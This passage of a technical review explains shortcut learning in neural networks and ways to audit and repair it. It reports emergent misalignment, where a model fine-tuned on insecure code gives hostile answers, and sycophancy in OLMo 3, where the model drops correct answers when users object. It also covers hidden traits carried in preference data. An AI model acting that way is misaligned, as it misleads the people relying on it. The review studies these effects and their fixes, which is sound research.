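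Marty and colleagues treat training as a compression problem. Suppose a sender and a receiver both have the same $N$ photographs, and the sender wants to transmit the labels in as few bits as possible. The sender can first transmit a prediction rule and then whatever the receiver needs to correct its predictions. If the rule gives the right label a probability $p$, the correction costs $-\log_2 p$ bits, so a confident right prediction costs almost nothing and a confident wrong one costs a lot. The total is

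$$L(\text{rule}) + N \cdot h(\text{rule}),$$

where $L$ is the number of bits needed to describe the rule and $h$ is the average cost per label. The sender pays $L$ once and $h$ for every photograph.

Marty and colleagues propose that a trained network behaves roughly like the rule with the lowest total. With little data, this is a simple rule, even if it makes many mistakes. The network moves from a shortcut to a more complex core feature only when the bits saved on the labels exceed the extra bits in the rule, which happens once $N$ passes

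$$N^* = \frac{L_{\text{core}} - L_{\text{shortcut}}}{h_{\text{shortcut}} - h_{\text{core}}} .$$

The numbers in this example are invented. A background rule takes 100 bits to describe and is right for 95% of photographs, so encoding the labels with it takes about 0.3 bits each. A bird rule takes 2,100 bits to describe and 0.1 bits per label. It saves 0.2 bits per photograph compared with the background rule, so it needs 10,000 photographs to make up for its extra 2,000 bits. A third rule combines the bird with the noise patterns of dozens of individual cameras, some of which belonged to photographers who worked mostly at lakes. It takes 12,100 bits to describe but only 0.05 bits per label.

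| Photographs | Background rule (bits) | Bird rule (bits) | Bird-and-camera rule (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | **400** | 2,200 | 12,150 |
| 10,000 | 3,100 | 3,100 | 12,600 |
| 100,000 | 30,100 | **12,100** | 17,100 |
| 200,000 | 60,100 | 22,100 | 22,100 |
| 1,000,000 | 300,100 | 102,100 | **62,100** |

More data removes the background shortcut at 10,000 photographs, but at 200,000 the model learns a shortcut based on the cameras. The camera shortcut would also score best on held-out photographs from the same photographers, so the change would look like an improvement on an ordinary test.

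The formula also gives a case in which more data never helps. If the background were right for 99% of photographs, encoding the labels with it would take about 0.08 bits each, less than the bird rule's 0.1. The background rule would then need fewer bits in total at every dataset size. Extra data from the same source helps only because it contains more exceptions to the shortcut, and only if the core feature handles those exceptions well enough to reduce the total number of bits.

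To test the idea, Marty and colleagues had to estimate $L$, which can't be read directly from a network, from how fast a network learns a feature. They trained networks on increasingly large samples in which only one feature was informative, and added up the excess loss on new examples before the predictions settled. A rule is simple by this measure if a network learns it from few examples.

The networks had to decide whether a handwritten digit was below 5. In one experiment, the digit's colour indicated the right label 75% of the time and its shape always did. Networks trained on few images relied on colour, while those trained on more relied on shape. In another experiment, colour alone carried no information about the label, and random label errors limited shape to 85% accuracy. A column of pixels at the edge of each image held one of 100 small patterns, which indicated which of two mappings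 from colour to label applied. A network that memorised the patterns could then use colour to predict the label without error. Networks relied on shape most at intermediate dataset sizes, and with more data they relied on the patterns instead.

Across all settings, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976. This is strong support, but it comes from small images and a network with two hidden layers, because each estimate of $L$ requires training many networks from scratch. The features were also easy to separate, and the description length of a feature such as a wing is unknown. Marty and colleagues point out that limiting the data can protect a network from complex unreliable cues, but a developer would need to know the competing rules to find the right limit.

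The kind of data matters as well as the amount. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) describes fine-tuning experiments on two models that answer questions about images, Llama-3.2-11B-Vision and Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The training set stayed the same size while the share of examples built around spurious correlations increased from 0% to 100%. Accuracy rose on types of spurious correlation that were absent from the training set but fell on ordinary examples, perhaps because the models had relied on shortcuts to answer those.

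### Larger networks

*An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (Sagawa, Raghunathan and Koh, 2020) found that enlarging a network well beyond the point where it fits all its training data could increase its error on minority groups while reducing its average error. The harm depended on the proportions of the majority and minority groups and on how cleanly the spurious feature appeared in the data.

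A large network can fit the training set by combining a spurious feature with memorisation, which a small network lacks the capacity to do. On Waterbirds, it could use the background for the 95% of photographs where that works and memorise the other 240 or so. Its training error would be zero, but the memorised examples would not help it classify a new photograph of a duck in a meadow. One remedy that Sagawa and colleagues propose is to discard majority examples, which makes the background a less reliable predictor of the label in the training set.

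The finding is narrower than its title suggests. Larger models did worse on the worst group when training gave extra weight to the minority groups. Without this weighting, worst-group error was high at every size, so larger models had little accuracy to lose. Pham, Chan and colleagues make a related objection in *Effect of Model Size on Worst-group Generalization*. They argue that the studies behind what they call a "popular belief" focus on cases where the subgroups have labels. Developers who don't know the spurious attribute have no such labels.

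In some recent language models, however, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) found that larger and more capable models were often more likely to abandon a correct answer when the user objected (*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*). Qwen3-32B, with 32 billion parameters, gave in 22.5 times as often as Qwen3-0.6B, with 0.6 billion. These are finished models that may differ in more than size, but the comparison gives no reason to expect that scale alone will remove the behaviour.

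Larger models may still be easier to audit. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) argue in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* that larger models encode abstract concepts in a form that is easier to read and holds across more contexts.

### A network may have learned the core feature anyway

A network can have poor worst-group accuracy even when it has learned the core feature. In the digit-and-vehicle experiment by Vasudeva and colleagues, refitting one layer raised worst-group accuracy from under 1% to 71%. Kirichenko and collaborators had already developed this procedure into a general fix in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022).

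In this procedure, the developer takes a network trained in the ordinary way, freezes every layer except the last, and refits the last layer from scratch on held-out examples with equal numbers from each group. The last layer of the earlier toy bird classifier computed $a + 3b$, with $a$ for the bird and $b$ for the background. In a balanced set, half of the birds of each type appear on land and half on water. The background no longer helps to predict the label, so the refitted last layer gives $b$ a weight near zero and relies on $a$.

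LaBonte and collaborators reported in 2023 that, surprisingly, refitting the last layer sometimes helped even when the held-out examples were as unbalanced as the training data. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025), Hill, LaBonte and colleagues first suspected that the reason was neural collapse, a tendency of the activations for each class to bunch around a single average during training. Majority examples would dominate that average and bias the last layer, whereas held-out examples would not have collapsed. But collapse didn't seem to occur within the usual length of training on any of their four benchmarks.

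The evidence pointed to group balance instead. Refitting on a held-out set with the same group balance as the training set gave no improvement over ordinary training, but refitting on a better-balanced set raised worst-group accuracy sharply. Some variants that use no group labels balance the groups indirectly. One of them, automatic feature reweighting, uses the original network's mistakes in place of group labels. It weights each held-out example by a factor proportional to $e^{-\gamma \hat{p}}$, where $\hat{p}$ is the probability that the network gave to the correct label and $\gamma$ is a setting. With $\gamma = 4$, a duck on land with $\hat p = 0.05$ counts about 37 times as much as a duck on water with $\hat p = 0.95$.

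Hill and colleagues tested the repair on two text benchmarks and on photographs of birds and faces. In one of the text benchmarks, MultiNLI, the task is to decide whether one sentence contradicts another, and the spurious feature is a negation word such as "not". The repair therefore works on text as well as images, but only if the network has already learned the core feature in ordinary training. It also needs examples that break the correlation. If every waterbird in the data is on water, no subset can be balanced. Refitting leaves the earlier layers unchanged, so the repaired network still encodes the background.

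### What pretraining brings with it

Many developers now start from a pretrained network, or encoder, that has already learned from a large collection of data without labels for the task. Marty and colleagues suggest this could help because, if pretraining has already built a representation of wings and bills, the bird rule has a shorter description and fewer labelled photographs are enough to justify it.

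Pretraining can also emphasise the wrong features before anyone has chosen a task. In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024) examined four pretrained image encoders. CLIP learns to match images with their captions, and PubMedCLIP is a version for medical images. SimCLR and Barlow Twins learn to give similar activations to two altered copies of the same image.

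These encoders don't output a class, so attribution maps can't explain a class prediction. Kauffmann and colleagues instead explained the similarity between two images, which they measured as the dot product of the encoder's activations for each. They used a method called BiLRP to divide this similarity score among pairs of regions, one from each image. If two X-rays count as similar because of their lungs, the largest contributions should come from pairs of lung regions.

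In PubMedCLIP, pairs of X-rays from COVID-19 patients counted as similar largely through contributions that linked the written annotations on one image to those on the other. A classifier built on this encoder separated COVID-19 from other cases with 88.6% accuracy, averaged over the two classes. Its data combined an older collection from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which had no COVID-19 cases, with a more varied one hosted on GitHub. The classifier got every NIH image right but raised false alarms on 10 of the 25 COVID-negative GitHub images in the test set, or 40%. Over all 70 negative test images, the false alarm rate was 14%, which looks far less serious.

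The other encoders relied on different cues. CLIP matched garbage trucks partly by a logo in the corner of the photograph. In photographs of fish, all three general encoders responded to the people and hardly to the fish. Kauffmann and colleagues then changed the test images so that the cue no longer predicted the class.

| Encoder | Cue | Accuracy on usual images | Accuracy when the cue stops helping |
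|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | Logo on trucks | 85.0% | 80.5% |
| CLIP | People with fish | 86.5% | 83.8% |
| SimCLR | People with fish | 82.2% | 78.6% |
| Barlow Twins | People with fish | 83.1% | 75.6% |

The accuracy of a comparable network trained with labels fell by 2 points on the fish and by less than 1 point on the trucks. The losses in the table are moderate, but every classifier that developers build on the same encoder can have the same weakness. Removing the parts of an early CLIP layer that responded most to text restored accuracy on the trucks with logos to 85.0%.

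Kauffmann and colleagues attribute these cues more to the training method than to the data. SimCLR and Barlow Twins train on random crops of each image, and a person in the middle of the frame reliably helps them match two crops of the same photograph. Reading text in an image helps CLIP because the text often matches the caption. This explanation is plausible, particularly because SimCLR and Barlow Twins relied on the truck itself, while CLIP relied on the logo. But CLIP also trained on different images, so the training method may not account for the whole difference.

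The problem extends to systems that look for defects in manufactured parts. One detector compared each photograph pixel by pixel with pictures of defect-free parts, and relied partly on fine-grained noise. When Kauffmann and colleagues replaced the image-shrinking software with a better version that smooths such noise, the share of defects missed rose from 4% to 26%. Adding a blur filter at the detector's input largely reversed the increase.

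A classifier built on a newer encoder can still rely on a spurious feature. Fel and colleagues fine-tuned DINOv2, an encoder pretrained without labels, on a version of Waterbirds in which every training bird had its usual background. Worst-group accuracy was 51.6%. They also trained a classifier for collapsed lungs on top of RAD-DINO, an encoder for chest X-rays. In the training set, every patient with a collapsed lung had a chest drain, the tube doctors use to treat the condition, and no other patient had one. Worst-group accuracy was 33.3%, compared with 56.0% after training on balanced groups. The encoders provided richer features, but the classifiers could still fit the training labels by using the background instead of the bird, or the drain instead of the lung.

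### Fine-tuning can tie a task to an unrelated trait

After pretraining, developers usually train language models further on task-specific data, which can carry its own correlations. In 2025, Jan Betley and collaborators reported that a model they fine-tuned to write insecure code began to give harmful or hostile answers to questions unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

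Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, explain it as a shortcut. The people who prepared the data had asked another model for code with hidden vulnerabilities, as if from someone with bad intentions. Each example therefore contained both a task, writing vulnerable code, and a persona, the malicious programmer. If $x$ is a prompt and $y$ an answer, we can write the model's behaviour as a sum over the personas it might adopt:

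$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_{\text{persona}} P(y \mid x, \text{persona})\; P(\text{persona} \mid x) .$$

Before fine-tuning, the second factor depends on the prompt, so a child's question tends to elicit a teacher persona. Fine-tuning on examples that all share one persona raises that persona's probability for every prompt, including prompts unlike those in the data. One of Betley's control experiments supports this account. When the same insecure code was requested for an educational purpose, the broad misalignment didn't appear.

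Gilligan-Lee and colleagues propose a way to find the unwanted trait, a persona shared by all the training examples, without naming it. Every example pushes the weights towards the persona in the same way, whereas the task's many parts push in different directions. After fine-tuning, the persona should therefore be the strongest single direction in the change to each weight matrix. Their theorem shows that if the persona's push is five times as strong as the task's, and the task is spread evenly over 25 directions, the overlap between the direction found and the true one is at least 0.92 out of 1, apart from sampling noise.

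Their repair, called GRASP, uses this direction in a second round of training. The developer fine-tunes once, records the strongest direction in each weight change, discards the fine-tuned weights and starts again. In the second round, GRASP subtracts the part of every gradient that lies along the recorded direction. The model keeps what it had already learned about the persona, but fine-tuning can't make it depend on the persona more.

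After ordinary fine-tuning, a 32-billion-parameter coding model gave misaligned answers to general questions 59.1% of the time, or 4.0% after removing incoherent answers. GRASP reduced both figures to zero, but the model still wrote vulnerable code in 92.3% of test cases, compared with 93.9% after ordinary fine-tuning. With a direction computed from labelled examples instead, misalignment returned to 9.8% of all answers after a second pass through the data.

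A third dataset, closer to what a company might use, consisted of 3,407 Reddit posts with financial advice, 70% of them right-leaning. After fine-tuning, the probability that a small model gave a right-leaning answer on topics such as immigration rose from 0.336 to 0.473, but only to 0.397 with GRASP. The quality score for financial content was 0.77 out of 5 without GRASP and 0.99 with it, both below the 1.69 the model scored before fine-tuning.

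GRASP depends on its assumptions, and Gilligan-Lee and colleagues chose datasets that plausibly satisfy them. When the intended task is narrow, the strongest direction could represent that task. For example, if someone fine-tuned a model to answer in French, the strongest direction would probably represent French, and GRASP would then block the behavior they wanted. A person still has to inspect the direction and judge whether it is spurious.

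### How OLMo 3 became sycophantic

Blank and colleagues studied a case in which the training data looked harmless, unlike the insecure-code data, where a reader would have seen that something was wrong with the code. They used the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3, a language model whose makers published its training data and versions of the model from successive stages of training. They gave the model 1,000 factual questions that it answered correctly, and then objected in one of eleven ways, from "Are you sure?" to "That's wrong! Acknowledge the mistake." The *sycophantic agreement rate* is how often the model then switches to a wrong answer.

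The rate was 12% after supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example responses. It rose to 32% after the next stage, direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of responses to the same prompt and trains the model to make the one marked "chosen" more likely relative to the one marked "rejected". The rate stayed about the same through the final stage of reinforcement learning.

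For 125,000 of the roughly 260,000 pairs, the developers of OLMo 3 generated every chosen response with Qwen3-32B and every rejected response with Qwen3-0.6B. The larger model writes better responses, which the "chosen" label was meant to mark, but it also gives in to objections 22.5 times as often as the smaller one. The label was tied to both properties in these pairs, and the student learned both.

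Blank and colleagues tested this by swapping the labels. Training on these pairs with their original labels gave a sycophancy rate of 35%. Marking the smaller model's responses as chosen instead gave a rate of 0.6%, well below the student's starting rate. They also trained 15 students on responses from different pairs of models. If $s_C$ and $s_R$ are the sycophancy rates of the models that produced the chosen and rejected responses, $\ln(s_C/s_R)$ accounted for 76% of the variation in the students' rates.

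The contrast between chosen and rejected responses contributed more to the increase in sycophancy than the chosen responses did. Training the model to imitate only the chosen responses produced less than half of the increase. Six other training methods that compare good and bad responses produced at least as much sycophancy as DPO.

### What the training data looked like

Only 4% of the examples were conversations with more than one turn. A text search found 11 in which the user corrected a fact, and the model didn't abandon a right answer in any of them. Blank and colleagues then had another language model judge every pair for agreement with the user's stated view. It found agreement in 5.93% of the chosen responses and 6.41% of the rejected ones. When exactly one response in a pair endorsed a false claim by the user, that response was chosen only 10.6% of the time. Taken at face value,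 training on this data should have made the model less sycophantic.

Fel and colleagues also used a judge model to look for sycophancy itself, which is narrower than agreement. The judge model flagged less than 1% of the data, and it again flagged more rejected responses than chosen ones.

Filtering the preference pairs did little to reduce sycophancy. Blank and colleagues scored each pair by how closely the difference in the model's activations between its two responses matched the change in behaviour from DPO. In earlier work, deleting 30,000 pairs chosen this way had reduced a different unwanted behaviour by 63%, but deleting 60,000 barely reduced sycophancy. Fel and colleagues used a better sycophancy direction and got a small but statistically significant reduction by deleting 30,000 pairs. However, the words that activated this direction most strongly looked much like those for a random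 direction, and many were formatting or the ends of sentences.

The likely explanation is that the signal is spread thinly over the whole dataset. Suppose that sycophancy shifts the difference between two responses by one hundredth of its usual random variation. Nobody could see this in a single pair, but over 125,000 pairs the average shift would be about 3.5 standard errors from zero, because random variation cancels out and the shift doesn't. Random samples of about 75,000 pairs were enough to produce the full effect, which fits this explanation. A developer could therefore delete over 70% of the data at random without weakening the effect.

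### A penalty on the internal direction

Since they could not find the problem in the examples, Fel and colleagues intervened in what the model learned from them. They first computed a direction $v$ for sycophancy from the difference between the SFT model's average activations with and without it. They then added a penalty to the DPO loss. Let $z$ be the activations at one layer and $s(z)$ the preference margin, which measures how strongly the model favours the chosen response. The penalty is the average of

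$$\big( \langle \nabla s(z), v \rangle \, \langle z, v \rangle \big)^2 .$$

The first factor measures how much the margin would change if the activations moved along the sycophancy direction, and the second measures how far they already lie in that direction. The product is large when sycophancy is present and the model uses it to tell the responses apart. The penalty therefore lets the model encode sycophancy as long as its preference doesn't depend on it.

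With this penalty and the same preference data, sycophancy stayed at about the SFT level, and the model kept nearly all of the gains from DPO on six benchmarks. Filtering the data, changing the reward and altering the prompts during training also reduced sycophancy, but each lost some of those gains, much as a lower learning rate would. The penalty also worked on models with 13 and 32 billion parameters. After training with the penalty, a new probe could still detect sycophancy perfectly in the 7-billion-parameter model.

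Other versions of the penalty, which added noise along the direction or swapped its value between examples, did not work here. The successful version also relied on knowing which trait to suppress. Fel and colleagues knew this because Blank and colleagues had already measured sycophancy, and they needed examples of it to compute $v$.

### What an audit of the data can miss

A person or model that audits training examples one at a time is looking for bad ones. In the OLMo 3 case there were hardly any, and those few suggested the wrong conclusion. A clean audit of this kind is therefore weak evidence about what a model will learn, especially when different models wrote the two sides of each comparison.

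Methods that analyze the dataset as a whole may do better. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) introduces SALVE, which recovers a written prompt describing a trait hidden in preference data. The paper tested it on 25,000 pairs, selected from 740,000 because they would transmit sycophancy or misalignment even though they looked unrelated to either, and the recovered prompts reflected the hidden trait. This was probably an easier case than OLMo 3, because the selection had concentrated the signal. When Blank and colleagues applied the same kind of selection to OLMo 3's Qwen pairs, a student trained on the selected pairs was hardly more sycophantic than one trained on random pairs.

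Records of which model wrote each response would have been more useful than the text of the responses. With those records, an auditor could have measured sycophancy in both models and predicted the direction of the change before training began. Testing the model before and after DPO would have shown the jump from 12% to 32% directly. However, an auditor would have had to think of sycophancy before running either check.

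## How can an image classifier be searched for spurious features nobody has named?

An auditor with no feature in mind can sort the evidence a classifier uses into groups and look at each group. This is practical with images because a person can often recognise a bird feeder or a logo in seconds. Spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy) groups attribution maps, which show where in each image the evidence lies. Class-wise neural PCA breaks down the activations just before the output into patterns that vary across images of the same class. Both methods produce candidates, and a person still has to decide which are spurious.

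### A copyright tag on photographs of horses

*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a set of 9,963 photographs covering 20 object classes. One was a deep network, and the other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that computes statistics of small image patches and feeds them into a linear classifier. The two were almost equally good at finding horses. Their average precision, which measures how well a classifier ranks horse photographs above the rest, was 81.6% for the deep network and 80.5% for the Fisher vector classifier.

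The attribution maps came from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which starts with the class score at the output and passes it back through the layers. If neuron $j$ has relevance $R_j$, and input $i$ contributed the amount $z_{ij}$ to its activation, then input $i$ receives

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}}\, R_j .$$

If a neuron has a relevance of 8 and its two inputs contributed 3 and 1, it passes 6 back to the first and 2 to the second, in proportion to their contributions. At the end, every pixel has a score, and the pixel scores add up to the class score.

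The deep network's maps highlighted the horse and its rider. The Fisher vector classifier's maps were often brightest in the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse photographs carried a copyright tag. When the researchers edited the tag out of a photograph, this classifier no longer recognised the horse, but the deep network's output hardly changed. When they added the tag to a picture of a sports car, the Fisher vector classifier labelled the car "horse". Nobody had noticed the tag for almost a decade, although many researchers had used the collection as a benchmark.

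### How SpRAy sorts the maps

Lapuschkin and colleagues found the tag by looking at maps one at a time, which nobody can do for a large dataset. SpRAy automates the sorting. For each class, the auditor takes these steps:

1. Compute an attribution map for every image.
2. Shrink each map to a 20 × 20 grid by adding up the relevance inside each cell.
3. Link each map to the few maps most similar to it.
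4. Find groups of maps with many links inside the group and few to the rest.
5. Look at some images from each group and work out what the classifier is using.

Step 4 uses spectral clustering. Let $W_{ij}$ be 1 if maps $i$ and $j$ are linked and 0 otherwise, and let $D$ be the diagonal matrix of each map's number of links. The number of zero eigenvalues of $L = D - W$ is the number of groups with no links between them.

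Take six maps that form two separate triangles. The eigenvalues are 0, 0, 3, 3, 3 and 3, and the two zeros correspond to the two triangles. Adding one link between the triangles changes the eigenvalues to 0, 0.44, 3, 3, 3 and 4.56. Only one is now exactly zero, but the jump from 0.44 to 3, called an eigengap, still indicates two groups. SpRAy looks for such gaps because groups in real data are rarely completely separate. (In practice it rescales $L$ so that an auditor can compare classes of different sizes.)

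SpRAy found four groups among the Fisher vector classifier's horse maps. One contained horses with riders, and another contained hurdles and other parts of a show-jumping course. The other two contained the tag, one in upright photographs and one in wide ones. The researchers also clustered the photographs themselves and, separately, the deep network's maps. Each set formed a single connected group. An auditor who had clustered only the photographs would probably have missed the tag, because it covers very few pixels.

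The researchers already knew about the tag, so this only tested the method. In the deep network, SpRAy found a feature of the class "aeroplane" that people had missed when they looked through the heatmaps of all 20 classes. The network accepts only square images, so the software had filled the space above and below wide photographs by copying the edge pixels. In pictures of aeroplanes this usually produced a plain blue strip, and one group of heatmaps was brightest there.

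Lapuschkin and colleagues then replaced the copied pixels in the padding. Random noise lowered the aeroplane score more than any other replacement they tried, while sky-blue padding raised the score in photographs without aeroplanes. The network still recognised aeroplanes mostly by the aeroplanes themselves, but its use of the padding could cause false alarms in a camera pointed at the sky.

### From twenty classes to a thousand

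The original SpRAy requires someone to read the eigenvalues for each class, which is easy with 20 classes but tedious with the 1,000 in ImageNet. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (Anders, Weber and colleagues, 2019) therefore gives each class a score for how clearly its maps separate into clusters. The score compares the distance between clusters with the spread inside them, averaged over several ways of dividing the maps. The auditor can then start with the highest-scoring classes.

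A high score is a reason to inspect the clusters, but not proof of a spurious feature, since aeroplanes on a runway and aeroplanes in flight could form two clear clusters without anything being wrong. The score can also be low when a spurious feature is present. If every photograph of a class had the same tag in the same corner, the maps might form one tight cluster, with no other cluster to separate it from. Anders and colleagues also point out that natural artefacts almost always appear beside genuine signs of the class, so they influence a network less than a deliberately planted trigger and are harder to detect.

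SpRAy also depends on the map showing the feature and on having enough images to form a cluster. Delzer and Bender found that it performs poorly with complex features and severely unbalanced groups.

### Finding where a known attribute appears

A hospital may suspect that a network uses a patient's sex to diagnose lung disease, without knowing which parts of an X-ray reveal it. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (Achara, Manickam and colleagues, 2026) addresses this kind of case with attribution maps from three networks. The first is the network under audit. The second, a reference network, learns the same task from data in which the suspected attribute is roughly balanced. The third, an attribute network, learns to predict that attribute.

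The method divides every map into a grid and ranks the cells by relevance. Let $u$, $v$ and $w$ be the ranked maps of the audited, attribute and reference networks for one image. The shortcut score is the correlation

$$\rho = \operatorname{corr}\left(r_{u|w},\; r_{v|w}\right),$$

where $r_{u|w}$ is what remains of $u$ after subtracting the part that $w$ predicts, and $r_{v|w}$ is the same for $v$. A high score means that the audited network and the attribute network emphasise the same places for reasons that the legitimate task doesn't explain. Swapping the roles of the attribute and reference networks gives a corresponding task score.

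Each correlation is proportional to a sum of products, one from each cell. If both remainders in a cell are two standard deviations above their averages, the cell contributes 4. The researchers map these contributions and group images with similar maps, usually into eight groups. An image can belong partly to several groups, which allows for more than one shortcut in it.

Achara and colleagues tested this on five datasets in which they had deliberately strengthened a correlation:

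| Dataset | Task | Attribute the auditor must know |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA (faces) | Blond hair or not | Gender |
| CheXpert (chest X-rays) | Fluid around the lungs | Recorded sex |
| Waterbirds | Landbird or waterbird | Background |
| Camelyon17 (tissue samples) | Tumour or normal tissue | Medical centre |
| ISIC2019 (skin lesions) | Melanoma or benign mole | Source of the image |

On the chest X-rays, the shortcut maps were brightest around the shadow of the breast and in areas below the lungs. In one of the CelebA groups, the audited network misclassified nine of the ten most typical images. Nine of the ten showed men, and eight showed people with blond hair. Blond men were a minority group in the training data.

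The groups also helped to find errors. The researchers used half of the test images to form groups and measure the error rate in each, then used the results to rank the images in the other half by risk of error. The riskiest fifth contained well over a fifth of the errors across the datasets.

The evidence that the maps show what the networks rely on is mixed. On Waterbirds, covering an eighth of the image lowered one network's accuracy by 18.5 points when the covered cells had high task contributions, and by 2.6 points when they were chosen at random. Covering cells with high shortcut contributions raised accuracy by 1.1 points but slightly widened the gap between the best and worst groups. A bright cell in a contribution map also isn't always one that the network uses, because cells that both networks rank unusually low can appear bright too, since the product of two negative numbers is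 positive.

This method is only partly a search for unnamed features, because the auditor must choose one attribute at a time and have labels for it. Anyone with enough labelled images from all four groups could already detect a problem by measuring worst-group accuracy. The method adds information about where the attribute appears in the images and whether it takes several forms.

### Inspecting one neuron at a time

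Attribution maps locate evidence in the image. Another way to search is to find out what each activation in the next-to-last layer responds to. In *Salient ImageNet*, Singla and Feizi (2021) did this for single neurons in a ResNet-50.

The search used an adversarially robust network, meaning one trained on images with small alterations chosen to cause mistakes. Changing an image to activate a neuron more strongly usually adds what looks like faint noise in an ordinary network, but in a robust network it often adds something recognisable, such as more wires in a picture of a cougar behind a fence.

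For each class, Singla and Feizi averaged each neuron's activation over the training images that the network assigned to that class, multiplied the average by the neuron's weight for the class, and ranked the neurons by the result. This measures how much a neuron typically adds to the class's logit. Some earlier work had looked for neurons linked to mistakes. Singla and Feizi chose not to, because that method would miss a spurious feature that leads the classifier to the right answer.

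Five crowd workers then reviewed each of the top five neurons for each class. They saw the five images that activated the neuron most, heatmaps, and versions of the images altered to activate it more. A neuron counted as spurious if most of the workers judged that it responded to the background or a separate object. Across 232 ImageNet classes, 160 of 1,160 neurons were spurious. In *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (2022), Singla, Moayeri and Feizi extended the search to all 1,000 classes and found 630 spurious class-neuron pairs, spread over 357 classes. In 15 classes, all five neurons were spurious.

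The labels can also help test other networks. Singla and Feizi added noise to the regions that a neuron highlighted and measured how much accuracy fell. For the class "drake", a standard ResNet-50 lost more than 40 points when they corrupted any of the spurious features, and less than 5 when they corrupted any of the core ones. This shows that the network needed the surroundings to recognise the drake, but not that the surroundings alone would make it predict "drake", which is what would make them harmful.

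Ranking neurons by their average contribution can rank a spurious feature too low when it is present in only some images. Suppose one neuron adds 1 to the hummingbird logit in every hummingbird photograph, and another adds 4 in the 15% that clearly show a feeder and nothing in the rest. The averages are 1 and 0.6, so the feeder neuron ranks lower. Ranking by variance would put it first, because its variance is 2.04 and the other neuron's is 0.

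### Principal components within a class

Neuhaus and colleagues use principal component analysis (PCA) to search for variation of this kind. PCA finds the direction in which a set of points varies most, then the direction of greatest variation perpendicular to the first, and so on. Each direction can combine many neurons, so the method doesn't require each neuron to correspond to one feature.

The calculation starts from the logit as a sum of weighted activations. For class $k$, collect the terms of that sum in a vector

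$$\psi_k(x) = w_k \odot \phi(x),$$

where $\odot$ means multiplying entry by entry. Weighting matters because a large activation with a weight near zero has almost no effect on the class. Let $\bar\psi_k$ be the average of this vector over the training images of class $k$, and let $v_1, \dots, v_D$ be the principal components of the deviations $\psi_k(x) - \bar\psi_k$ within the class. Each $v_l$ has length 1 and is perpendicular to the others.

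Two numbers determine how much component $l$ contributes to the logit. The first, $d_l(x) = v_l^{\top}\big(\psi_k(x) - \bar\psi_k\big)$, measures how far the image deviates from the class average along the component. The second, $s_l$, is the sum of the component's entries, and converts that distance into a change in the logit. The contribution is their product:

$$\alpha_l(x) = s_l \, d_l(x) .$$

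Write $\bar f_k$ for the logit that an image at the class average would receive. Adding all the contributions to it recovers the image's own logit exactly:

$$f_k(x) = \bar f_k + \sum_{l=1}^{D} \alpha_l(x) .$$

For example, suppose there are two activations and an image deviates from the class average by $(3, 1)$, which puts its logit $3 + 1 = 4$ above the average. Let the components be $v_1 = (0.8, 0.6)$ and $v_2 = (-0.6, 0.8)$.

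| Component | Distance along the component | Sum of its entries | Contribution to the logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $v_1$ | $3 \times 0.8 + 1 \times 0.6 = 3$ | 1.4 | 4.2 |
| $v_2$ | $3 \times (-0.6) + 1 \times 0.8 = -1$ | 0.2 | −0.2 |

The contributions add up to 4, as they should. Nearly all of the excess comes from the first component. If the images with the highest values of $\alpha_1$ all show feeders, the auditor has found a candidate spurious feature and knows how much it adds to this image's logit.

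### From 2,048 components to ten

The robust ResNet-50 in this search has 2,048 activations in the next-to-last layer, so each class has 2,048 components. Neuhaus and colleagues kept the 128 with the largest variance. For each one, they started from a plain grey image and adjusted its pixels, within a limit, to make $\alpha_l$ as large as possible. The resulting picture shows what the component responds to. For the feeder component, it shows parts of a feeder and no bird.

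They then measured the network's confidence that each picture belonged to the class, and kept the ten components with the highest confidence. This step favours harmful features because the procedure maximises only one component. If the network is still confident that the picture shows a hummingbird, that component alone may be enough to trigger the label.

A machine-learning researcher looked at the ten components for each class, along with the five training images in which each was strongest and heatmaps of the regions responsible. To count as spurious, a component had to meet three conditions:

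- The synthetic picture mainly showed an object that did not belong to the class.
- The five training images consistently showed the same object.
- The heatmaps were brightest away from the class object.

This took about 45 seconds per class and 13 hours in all. After the second person's check, 322 spurious features remained across 233 of the 1,000 classes. They include graffiti for "freight car", eucalyptus leaves for "koala" and a US flag for "flagpole".

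The single-neuron search found almost twice as many, but its criterion was looser, since most workers only had to agree that the highlighted region was off the main object. Neuhaus and colleagues also compared the two methods on the network Singla and Feizi used. The top five neurons for a class often responded to nearly the same thing. In the worst class for neurons, two of them shared one of their five most activating images in 28 cases, compared with 10 cases in the worst class for the top five components.

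Overlap between neurons wastes the auditor's time and can hide features. For the class "groom", four of the top five neurons responded to very similar images, yet crowd workers labelled three of them spurious and one core. The components for that class separated the bride, the ceiling lights, and trees and bushes. For "hummingbird", the components included the feeder, which was missing from the top five neurons.

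PCA also misses any feature that adds the same amount to every image of a class, because such a feature has no variance and won't appear in any leading component. Ranking by the average would put that feature near the top, so the two methods are partly complementary. Nobody knows how many spurious features ImageNet classifiers have in total, so we can't tell from 322 or 630 what share the searches found.

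### Do other classifiers share these features?

Searching one robust network would be of little use if no other network relied on the same features. To test whether others did, Neuhaus and colleagues looked for photographs that contained a spurious feature but no object of the class. They ranked the 9 million photographs in OpenImages, a public collection, by $\alpha_l$ and checked the top 625 that the robust network assigned to the class. For the features they illustrate, between 77 and 179 of these photographs showed no object of the class, yet three ordinary classifiers also assigned them to that class. For "hummingbird", many showed red flowers.

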